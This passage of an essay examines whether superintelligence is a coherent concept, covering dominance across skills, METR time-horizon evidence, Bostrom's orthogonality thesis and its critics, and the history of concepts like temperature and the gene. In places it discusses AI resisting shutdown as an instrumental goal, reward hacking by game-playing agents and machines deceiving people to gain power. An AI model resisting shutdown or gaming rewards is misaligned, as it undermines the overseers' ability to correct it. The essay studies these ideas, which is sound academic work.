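Lewis argues that nearly all tests have a milder form of this fault, because they can show which of two systems is better but not how much better. A pupil with six right answers out of ten is probably better at maths than one with four, but isn't 50% better. The best chess programs now never lose to a human, but it would be odd to call them infinitely better at chess. Thermodynamics gave the degrees on a thermometer a meaning beyond "hotter" and "colder", and Lewis hopes that someone may one day do the same for measures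 of intelligence. Until then, claims that one system is more intelligent than another are much safer than claims about how much more intelligent it is.

### Dominance

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. It gives the example of a baseball centre fielder, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit accurately and hard. No formula combines these skills into one, yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better than the blogger because each is far ahead in every skill.

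This relation is called dominance. One system dominates another if it does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. The invented scores below show how ranking by dominance differs from ranking by average score. The best human in each domain scores 100.

| | Maths | Coding | Persuasion | Planning | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
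| Best human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 300 | 200 | 60 | 60 | 155 | 98 |
| B | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| C | 400 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 275 | 230 |

A, a savant system, is well ahead of B and the best human with equal weights, but falls behind both if persuasion and planning count for more. If maths and coding are weighted equally, A overtakes B once the two subjects together carry more than about 26% of the total weight, and we can't determine from the meaning of "intelligence" whether they should. C is ahead in every column, so it beats A, B and the best human under any weights.

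Dominance also holds when examiners change their marking without changing anyone's rank in any subject. Suppose they compress the top of the range in maths and coding, so that A's 300 and 200 become 130 and 120, C's 400 and 300 become 140 and 130, and the other scores stay the same. A's equally weighted average drops from 155 to 92.5, which is below the best human's, but C still dominates everyone. Dominance depends only on the order of scores within each domain, and Lewis points out that tests are better at measuring order than distance.

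But dominance alone doesn't show that a system is "far" more intelligent. B also dominates the best human, but by a margin that few people would call superintelligence. Each domain needs its own standard for a large gap, and some have convenient units, such as time or the number of people needed to match the machine. For instance, a test could give the machine a day for the job and the best human a year, then check whether the machine still wins in every domain. Those durations are arbitrary, like the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers, but using them doesn't require anyone to decide how much persuasion is worth a given amount of maths. "Far more intelligent than any human" therefore has a usable meaning without a single scale of intelligence, at least for a system like C.

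### Objections to dominance

Someone still has to choose which skills go in the table. A reader commented on CITP's post that we know fairly well which skills a centre fielder needs, but may not know as well which ones make up intelligence. If we delete persuasion and planning from the table, A dominates B. C may not have hands, so if we add tying shoelaces, it may no longer dominate the best human.

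Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer could simulate. If one agent chooses tea where another chooses coffee, there is a possible environment that rewards the tea-drinker forever and gives the coffee-drinker nothing, and another in which the reverse is true, so each agent outperforms the other somewhere. One agent can dominate another only on a restricted list of environments, and people have to decide what goes on that list.

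That is less damaging than the problem of weights. A small change in the weights can put A ahead of B or behind it, but a critic who doubts that C dominates the best human must name a domain missing from the list and show that the human does better there. If the only such domains are trivial or contrived, C's lead is secure for most purposes. The purpose of the comparison also narrows the choice of domains. Someone worried about losing control of a machine will care whether it is better than people at strategy and deception, but not whether it can judge wine. People can make such a list without a complete theory of intelligence, because they can compare results on tasks without knowing which mental skills produced them.

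Bostrom's definition also doesn't require strict dominance, since "virtually all" domains allows some exceptions. A hypothetical system D has the same scores as C except for 95 in planning. It doesn't dominate the best human, but it has the higher average unless planning carries more than about 95% of the weight. Unlike strict dominance, this calculation depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, but it still shows that a single weak spot need not make the comparison arbitrary.

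A machine like C might also never exist. Kelly thought the engineer's rule that you can't optimise everything at once applies to minds, so a general-purpose mind will do many things fairly well and none of them best. He observed that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can beat people at running, lifting and cutting. But combining programs is probably easier than combining a crane with a lathe, and a set of specialist programs that pass work to one another could count as one system.

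Hoel's argument in The Intrinsic Perspective starts from the "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics, under which any method that does better on one class of problems does worse on another. He acknowledges that the theorems cover every possible problem, regardless of how likely each is to occur, and relies instead on a looser principle from evolution. An organism fitter than every other species in every habitat would have to resist heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution can't produce such an organism, even though we can define it, and Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence.

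One reader of the essay replied persuasively that the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may well be a boundary at which every gain brings a loss elsewhere, but humans could be far from it. Similarly, machines can be much faster than we are while staying far below the speed of light. Hoel set the bar at a system that performs all functions perfectly, but C only requires a system to beat people. In a later update, he admitted that single AI systems had become good at many tasks in a way he had not expected, though he still believes true superintelligence is impossible.

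If he and Kelly are right, superintelligence is a clear concept with no instances. Systems like A would exist, and some might be dangerous, but the concept wouldn't help researchers identify them, so they would have to track particular abilities instead.

### What the 2026 evidence looks like

The most widely used single scale for current AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this time horizon doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America,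 2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

Time horizons are measured in hours, but it isn't clear what a doubling means for capability. By the figures Lewis uses, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the invention of computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests instead that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady progress in ability would appear as exponential growth in hours.

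The METR report's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The problem was already serious in March, when Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval was wide because the model had solved nearly everything in the test, which had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only estimated how long a human would take. Other tests also leave little room for a much better model to score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark.

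Unsolved problems don't have this ceiling, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve mathematical problems that had been open for a long time. People and the model together did what the best people had not managed alone, but their joint work makes it hard to tell how far ahead the model is by itself. METR's scale can't measure tasks that no human has completed, because they have no human completion time, so it stops working at the point where a system begins to exceed everyone.

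The same generation of models does much worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America describes two of METR's open-ended tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Training may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

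Compared with people, the models of late 2026 have a savant profile. They are much closer to A in the table than to C, and whether they are "more intelligent than humans" overall depends on how much weight each ability gets. A single scale works better for comparing models with one another, because a model that is ahead on one benchmark is usually ahead on others. The profile could change, but if models catch up with people in judgement, it may be difficult to tell, because human experts have to do the grading and can't easily recognise judgement much better than their own.

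## Does the argument for danger keep to one meaning of intelligence?

"Intelligence" can be clear enough for comparing two systems and still change its meaning halfway through an argument. Critics think this happens in the best-known argument that superintelligence is dangerous, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Capability: a machine can become far more intelligent than any human.
2. Power: greater intelligence gives greater power over what happens.
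3. Goals: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
4. So a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be catastrophic.

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The goal premise comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which named it the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. One such agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom added that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, because these help achieve almost any final goal. A machine with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore resist being switched off.

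The critics' charge is equivocation. Gray knew of no case of it in Bostrom's work, but other readers believe they have found several.

### Three senses in Bostrom's book

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on a forum for effective altruists, finds three senses of intelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. In the broad sense, intelligence is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can. In the quantitative sense, it is a single measurable amount of general mental effectiveness, rather like IQ. In the planning sense, it is skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

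According to the post, Bostrom used different senses of intelligence at different steps. He argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI because building AI is a cognitive task, which uses the broad sense. He then described exponential growth, in which the rate of improvement depends on the current level of intelligence, and that seems to need a single quantity. He also expected the machine to gain six "superpowers" (strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence), and only a machine with broad abilities would plausibly have them all. But he used the planning sense when he defended the goal premise.

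The post rates how plausible four outcomes would be in each sense:

| Outcome | Broad | Quantitative | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine pulls ahead of humans quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Machine gains all six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Machine has absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Machine never changes its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

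Every column contains at least one rating of "highly unlikely", so no single sense of intelligence supports the whole argument. But the post describes the ratings as subjective, and some of them are doubtful.

One commenter replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once, and a simple model supports this. Suppose a machine has two separate abilities, programming (P) and chip design (C), each improving at a rate proportional to the other, so that dP/dt = kC and dC/dt = kP. If the two start level, both grow exponentially, as e^(kt), although neither equation contains a quantity called intelligence. Growth would slow if k fell as the easy improvements ran out, or if some other ability held these two back. The post itself suggests that many abilities might have to improve in the right balance. Whether they would is an engineering question, and the argument for danger doesn't depend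 on the answer. A machine that took fifty years to pull ahead could be just as dangerous, although people would have longer to prepare.

The post also questions whether a skilled planner could use language or manipulate people. But a planner working among people has to predict what they will say and do. A planner without social skills would plan well only in settings such as chess.

The rating for absurd goals is harder to dismiss. Human cognitive abilities include pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own desires, and according to the post, a machine good at all this is extraordinarily unlikely to care only about paperclips. The commenter answered that some famous intellectuals have made terrible moral errors, and that a deeply reflective machine might conclude that existence is bad on balance and try to end life. These examples show that reflection doesn't guarantee good goals, but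 not that a goal as odd as making paperclips would survive it.

### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon developed this objection more carefully in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They accept the goal premise, and they accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. But they think these claims can't be combined into an argument for danger, because they rely on different meanings of intelligence. They think a machine that escapes human control needs general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, while the goal premise is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal.

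Müller and Cannon tried to repair the argument by using one sense of intelligence throughout. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, chess programs that beat everyone already have a great deal of it, yet they threaten nobody because they take nothing beyond the board into account. A dangerous chess program would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that more electricity or a dead opponent would help it win. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

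If both premises are about general intelligence, they see no reason why a machine that can think about more than the game would not also ask whether winning matters. Their example is a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They complain that people who fear AI expect such a program to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Killing all humans has negative utility", a distinction they find arbitrary.

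In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes considering a thought from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, then killing everyone has exactly zero utility, and the statement that it has negative utility is false.

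He applied the same reasoning to changes of goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would yield, so it will nearly always keep its goal. Häggström imagined an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a mountain. The maximiser agrees, but only because the deal leaves more paperclips in existence.

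Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do revise their goals after thinking about them. Häggström suggested that people may do this because they are confused about what they want. A simpler explanation is that people have many goals and can judge one by the others. A banker who resigns to spend more time with her children already cared about them. A machine with one fixed goal has no other goals to judge it by, but a real machine trained on human writing and human approval might have a mixture of motives similar to ours. Häggström acknowledged that part of his reply is circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

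Häggström also allowed one exception. A superintelligence would behave morally if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if whoever knows them is compelled to act on them. He doubted that all three conditions hold. Even if they do, the result might be bad for us, since morality could turn out to favour replacing humans with happier beings.

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), notes that some of these ideas are fairly popular among philosophers. In a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, 65% accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement brings a motive or a reason to act. But Dung argues that internalism would protect nobody, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgement.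 If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist concludes only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

According to Dung, refuting the goal premise would require showing that a machine can't acquire certain abilities without having certain goals. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something close to this, that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical considerations may develop together. Reinforcement learning is some evidence against it. Researchers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, and video-game programs have become expert at collecting points by moving in circles without playing the game as intended. Dung left open whether abilities and goals would still be independent in a machine that could handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

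I don't think Müller and Cannon have found a fatal ambiguity.

Their distinction does separate being able to examine a goal from being moved to change it, and only evidence about real machines can show how often the two go together. Müller and Cannon's conclusion is also milder than it first appears. They allow that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, and deny only that it would be superintelligent. Someone choosing what to research will care more about that damage than about whether the AI counts as superintelligent.

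### Intelligence and power

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding (2018) criticizes the power premise by separating the ability to achieve goals from advanced cognitive abilities, such as those that IQ tests measure. He wrote that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and there would be no additional energy to run them. Cleverer engineers could improve the machines, but most machines already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double that efficiency a couple of times at most. Much of what people can achieve depends on tools and culture that no single brain contains.

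Vinding thinks people move between the two meanings without noticing. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which makes it obvious that intelligence brings power. Then they point to computers' growing cognitive abilities as evidence that AI will soon have more of that ability. He observes that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth held fairly steady or declined slightly.

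That record is weaker evidence about a machine that could do all the cognitive work, because earlier computers still had to wait for people to do the rest. A machine also wouldn't need more efficient engines to gain power if it could persuade or deceive the people who own the existing ones. But Vinding is right that showing it could do so requires evidence about persuasion and deception, and a high score on a reasoning test isn't evidence of either.

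An agent's power also depends on its starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that plays chess at a rating of about 3500. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. This estimate is extrapolated from the value of one pawn, not measured in actual games, and may exaggerate the handicap. Still, a competent player with a full set of pieces would beat an opponent who had only a king, however skilled that opponent was.

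Jebari and Lundborg (2020) separate intelligence from breadth in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*. They call a machine superintelligent with regard to its own goal if it pursues that goal better than any human could. AlphaZero qualifies because its only "desire" is to arrange pieces into a winning position, and it does this better than any human. A cat doesn't qualify, although it can act in many more situations.

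Jebari and Lundborg also argued that a narrow desire can't grow into a broad one by itself. A hungry rabbit that sees a salad forms the desire to eat it, but AlphaZero's desire could never lead it to look for opponents, let alone to make paperclips. They concluded that a specialised program won't become a general agent just by getting better at its speciality.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that, as Jebari and Lundborg use the term, a rock could be superintelligent if its goal were to behave like a rock. Requiring the rock to outperform humans doesn't help, because a rock is better at doing nothing than a person, who eventually has to eat. Ngo traced the problem to a misquotation. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve "goals", but Jebari and Lundborg had written "its goals". An agent with one very easy goal can meet the misquoted definition, whereas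 the original requires success at many different goals.

Ngo also pointed out that training can change a system's desires from outside. Even if AlphaZero can't develop broader desires by thinking about chess, a developer's training program might produce a system that has them. He did agree with Jebari and Lundborg that intelligence and agency are different, since a system might be able to achieve many goals without pursuing any.

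### The argument with one definition throughout

A simple test for equivocation is to replace the suspect word with the same definition everywhere. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) did something similar by replacing "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer". People associate intelligence with good qualities such as honesty and carefulness, and Muehlhauser and Helm wanted a term that would not lead readers to expect those qualities.

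If intelligence is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, the argument becomes:

1. A machine can become far better than any human at achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments.
2. The better a machine is at this, the more power it has over what happens.
3. A machine with almost any level of this ability could have almost any final goal.
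4. So a machine that is far better than any human at this, and has the wrong final goal, could be catastrophic.

The capability premise now needs more evidence than high scores in maths and coding, because the machine must also succeed where results depend on laboratories, money and other people's cooperation. AlphaZero fails this test, and so do current models with a savant profile. According to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* (2025), some researchers see emerging superintelligence in the same results from these models that others see as improvements at particular tasks.

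The comparison must also be fair. A machine with a data centre and a bank account would easily outperform a person with neither, but we would learn little from that about which is more able.

The power premise is now close to true by definition. If the environments include the world we live in, being good at achieving goals there is a kind of power. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defines intelligence by the work it does, which is predicting the world and steering it towards an outcome. A review in the magazine Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, raises the same objection, arguing that including steering builds the conclusion into the premise. It gives the example of Google Maps, which can predict how long a commute will take but can't clear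 the traffic.

The review is right that the power premise depends heavily on the definition. But defenders still have to show, under the capability premise, that someone could build a machine that steers, because a definition can't establish that. The review also claims that language models cannot act in the world, which is hard to maintain now that they complete long software tasks on their own.

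Part of the power premise still needs evidence, too. A "wide range" of environments might not include the one that matters most, in which the machine runs on a company's computers and the staff can switch it off. The machine might be at as great a disadvantage there as AlphaZero would be if it started a chess game without its queen. A machine that outperforms every individual might also still lose to thousands of people working together.

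With this definition, the goal premise no longer depends on a narrow kind of intelligence. A machine that can achieve a wide range of goals can write an excellent essay on ethics, or examine its own goals, if that is the task. It therefore has the abilities that Müller and Cannon associate with general intelligence, but it doesn't follow from the definition that it has a motive to act on what it writes. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference in terms of prediction and steering. Good forecasters tend to agree because there is only one world to check their forecasts against, but two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. The definition is compatible with Railton's suggestion that some abilities and some values develop together, so evidence is needed to settle whether they do.

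The word "could" is also ambiguous. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim that a superintelligence with bad goals is possible in theory, then arguing as if they had shown that one is likely, and suggests that this leads people to give AI work too high a priority. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. We can't infer from either claim which goals a company's training methods are likely to produce.

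The conclusion follows from the restated premises once we add that the machine acts on its goals and is in a position to do great harm, but it is only about what could happen. Häggström went further, estimating a roughly 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years. He based that estimate on a book-length argument of his own, not on these premises alone.

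## How precise must a concept be to guide research?

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can recognise the danger without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another supplement to their book, they treat "intelligence" as a label for something people have observed but don't yet understand well. Something about human brains explains why humans, and not chimpanzees, have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years, and why humans have built particle accelerators, developed agriculture and written novels. It is useful to have a name for it.

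One argument is that a forest fire burns people who know nothing about the chemistry of fire, so something can be deadly before anyone has defined it. Another is that people made fires long before they understood them, so engineers could build an intelligent machine without knowing what intelligence is.

Both arguments count against the view that a vague term can't refer to a real danger. But a critic who ranks superintelligence research low can accept both and still doubt that anyone can usefully study the danger before it arrives. People who knew no chemistry learned from watching fires, most of them small, to clear the brush around a village and keep water nearby, but there is no small superintelligence for researchers to learn from.

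The Nobel Prizes are evidence of a gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans. The argument for danger needs a second gap, above humans, and nobody has observed one that spans all domains. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chess programs are already superhuman in one domain, and ask what will happen when machines are superhuman at science, persuasion and strategy. That is a natural question, but researchers may not be able to make progress on it with a loosely defined term and no superintelligence to study. Scientists have often worked for decades using terms they couldn't define, with mixed results.

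### Temperature before it had a definition

The philosopher Hasok Chang became interested in thermometers because he couldn't see how anyone had ever checked one. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, a physicist has to compare its expansion with the real temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. A good theory of heat would also do, but testing the theory requires a thermometer. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang describes how scientists got around this circularity. They adopted a standard they knew to be doubtful, used it to learn about heat, and then corrected the standard, a process he calls epistemic iteration.

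People first judged temperature by touch. Around 1600, they began to use thermoscopes, glass tubes in which a fluid expanded as it warmed. Thermoscopes had no numbers, and people trusted them because they generally agreed with touch. But touch can be inconsistent. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives a single reading for the lukewarm water, so people started to trust it over touch.

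Putting numbers on temperature required fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of that name, lists some early candidates, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in. Even the boiling point of water, which looked like a better candidate, turned out to vary. After the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, the water didn't boil until 112°C. Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam above boiling water instead, since its temperature was much steadier. A century later, John Aitken found that steam without dust can cool below its usual temperature before it condenses, so the steam point had worked because air on Earth is nearly always dusty.

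Thermometers filled with different liquids still gave different readings between the fixed points. When mercury showed 50°C, alcohol showed 44 and water 26. De Luc tried to find the most accurate liquid by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should produce a temperature halfway between the two. Mercury came closest, but his method assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

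In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a way that hardly depended on theory, by checking only whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed. According to the NYU notes, when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), this showed that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but didn't prove that they were correct.

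A definition that didn't depend on any particular substance came last. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based it on an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat Q₁ at a hot place, turns some of it into work and releases the rest, Q₂, at a cold place. In 1854 he defined the ratio of the two temperatures as the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and releases 300, the hot place has four-thirds the absolute temperature of the cold one. Nobody can build such an engine because it would have to run without friction. Thomson and James Joule therefore worked out how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour, and found that an air thermometer at 300°C reads only about 0.4 of a degree too low. The NYU notes describe a later refinement that is circular. Physicists used uncorrected air-thermometer readings to estimate the correction, applied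 it, and could then repeat the calculation with the better readings. This method works as long as each correction is smaller than the last.

Physicists had learned a great deal about heat by the time the definition arrived, about 250 years after the first thermoscopes. Chang accepts that iteration can fail, and calls alchemy "a glorious dead end".

### The gene, caloric and vital force

"Gene" has never had a single exact definition, unlike "temperature", which eventually got one. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined "gene" in 1909 without tying it to any theory. He used it to mean only "something" in the reproductive cells that helps determine a property of the organism.

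Biologists could still do exact work with the concept of a gene. Starting in 1910, Thomas Hunt Morgan crossed mutant fruit flies and counted which traits the offspring inherited together. Two unrelated traits would stay together half the time, and two effects of the same gene always would, but some pairs fell in between. Morgan inferred that the genes for these pairs lay along the same chromosome, and that genes close together were less likely to be separated when chromosomes exchange segments. He and his students used how often genes separated to measure the distance between them, and drew maps of genes decades before anyone knew what genes were made of.

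The discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 seemed to settle that a gene is a stretch of DNA carrying the instructions for one protein. Biologists then found that genes can overlap, and that cells cut up and rejoin the copied instructions, so one stretch can yield several proteins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, different branches of biology now use different concepts, and some historians think the word is useful "exactly because of its overall vagueness", since it lets separate fields share results. But vagueness explains only part of the word's usefulness, because Morgan's group and later laboratories usually had a fairly definite rule for what counted as a gene in the experiment at hand.

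Caloric had the opposite history. Eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid, which they called caloric, and the concept was clear enough to calculate with. One school held that the caloric in a body equals its capacity for heat multiplied by its absolute temperature. Water has a greater capacity than ice, so ice needs extra caloric to melt without getting warmer. Dividing that extra heat by the difference in capacity should give the melting point's distance from absolute zero. William Irvine calculated absolute zero to be about −900°F. Dalton's results ranged from −4,000 to −11,000°F, and Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace's from −600 to −14,000°C. (The actual value is −273°C, or −460°F.) Count Rumford boiled water using only the friction from boring a cannon, and argued that heat can't be a substance if the supply never runs out. Physicists gave up caloric after Joule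 showed that work and heat can be converted into each other. The concept had still been useful, because Thomson began from a theory of heat engines that treated heat as something that is never used up, like the water passing through a waterwheel.

The concept of vital force, a special power that some biologists believed living things had, was less useful. In the 1890s Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each grew into a complete, smaller larva. He concluded that no mechanism could do this and that a non-physical agent must be directing the growth. The experiment was excellent, but the idea of such an agent didn't help anyone predict the result of the next one, because nobody could say how much of the agent an embryo had or what result would show that it was absent.

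Temperature, the gene, caloric and vital force all started with examples that nearly everyone accepted. Fire is hot, children resemble their parents, and a dog is alive but a stone isn't. Temperature and the gene also had crude measures, and people could find the errors in one measure by using another. The measures of caloric disagreed wildly, which was a good reason to doubt it. Vital force had no measure, so no experiment could correct it. The precision of the first definition made little difference, since caloric's was much clearer than Johannsen's definition of the gene.

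### The case against vague goals

A vague term can also do damage while researchers wait for it to become clearer. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that this is happening with AGI. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for AI researchers to choose good goals. One of them, "supercharging bad science", is about research methods and has three parts.

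The first problem is underspecification. If researchers don't say exactly what they are looking for, they can't design a test that could show their claim is false, and readers can't tell whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. For example, one group cited a model's skill at linking objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination".

Researchers also confuse science with engineering. A typical machine-learning paper reports that a new system scores well on a benchmark. This may show that the system works, but often the paper doesn't state a hypothesis about why, or say what result would have counted against it.

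The third part is the blurring of exploratory research, in which people explore a new area, and confirmatory research, in which they test a hypothesis they already hold. Suppose a team tries a new training method on twenty tasks, sees an improvement on two, and writes the paper as if it had predicted those two. The improvements could be due to chance, because with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a worthless method will appear to help on about one task in twenty. A vague goal makes this kind of reporting harder to spot, because improvement on almost any two tasks can pass for progress towards AGI.

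These are real faults, but it is less clear how much the word "AGI" contributes to them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues rely on earlier critics of machine learning, who found the same problems in work unrelated to AGI, and they don't compare papers that use the term with papers that don't. They also concede that a better definition might avoid some of the traps. They would still oppose making AGI the field's main goal, because they want researchers to pursue many specific goals and think the word encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it.

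They mention superintelligence only in passing, as another term whose meaning people dispute because their values differ. Researchers probably blur exploratory and confirmatory work more when they study superintelligence than when they study AGI. Suppose a model in a lab test tries to prevent its own shutdown. A researcher could report this as confirming a prediction about superintelligence. If the model had allowed the shutdown, the same researcher could say it wasn't intelligent enough yet. Neither result tests the prediction unless someone has said beforehand how capable a model must be for the prediction to apply.

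Two of the other traps also apply here. An "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and assume they mean the same thing, as often happens with "superintelligence." "Generality debt" is the habit of postponing hard decisions by appealing to a system's generality. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" has this problem unless a researcher lists the domains.

The "goal lottery", in which money or luck decides what researchers aim for, mostly affects those who want to build superintelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI defining AGI by economically valuable work. A company can claim to have reached a vague goal by choosing an easy definition of it. Someone who studies superintelligence as a danger has no such goal to redefine, but may be tempted to treat every alarming result as an early sign of it. The remaining traps are pretending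 that technical goals involve no values and excluding most people from setting them. A sharper definition might expose the pretence but would do little about the exclusion.

### Deconfusion

Some researchers have tried to clarify unclear concepts first, which MIRI calls "deconfusion". Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, explains it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so a ten-year-old might subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that eight is zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were almost as confused. Georg Cantor later proposed that two infinite collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Adding eight members to an endless list doesn't change its size in this sense, so "infinity minus infinity"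 has no single answer, and any student can now learn this without being as clever as Cantor.

Soares includes "isn't intelligence an incoherent concept" in a list of things serious people said in 1998 that sound confused today. But he also wrote that MIRI was still confused about how to state the alignment problem, which is roughly how to make an AI pursue what its developers intend. For instance, he couldn't say exactly what separates reasoning about a Go board from reasoning about the real world. Reasoning about the real world doesn't require an accurate picture of it, since a hunter-gatherer who thinks the forest is full of spirits is still clearly reasoning about the world.

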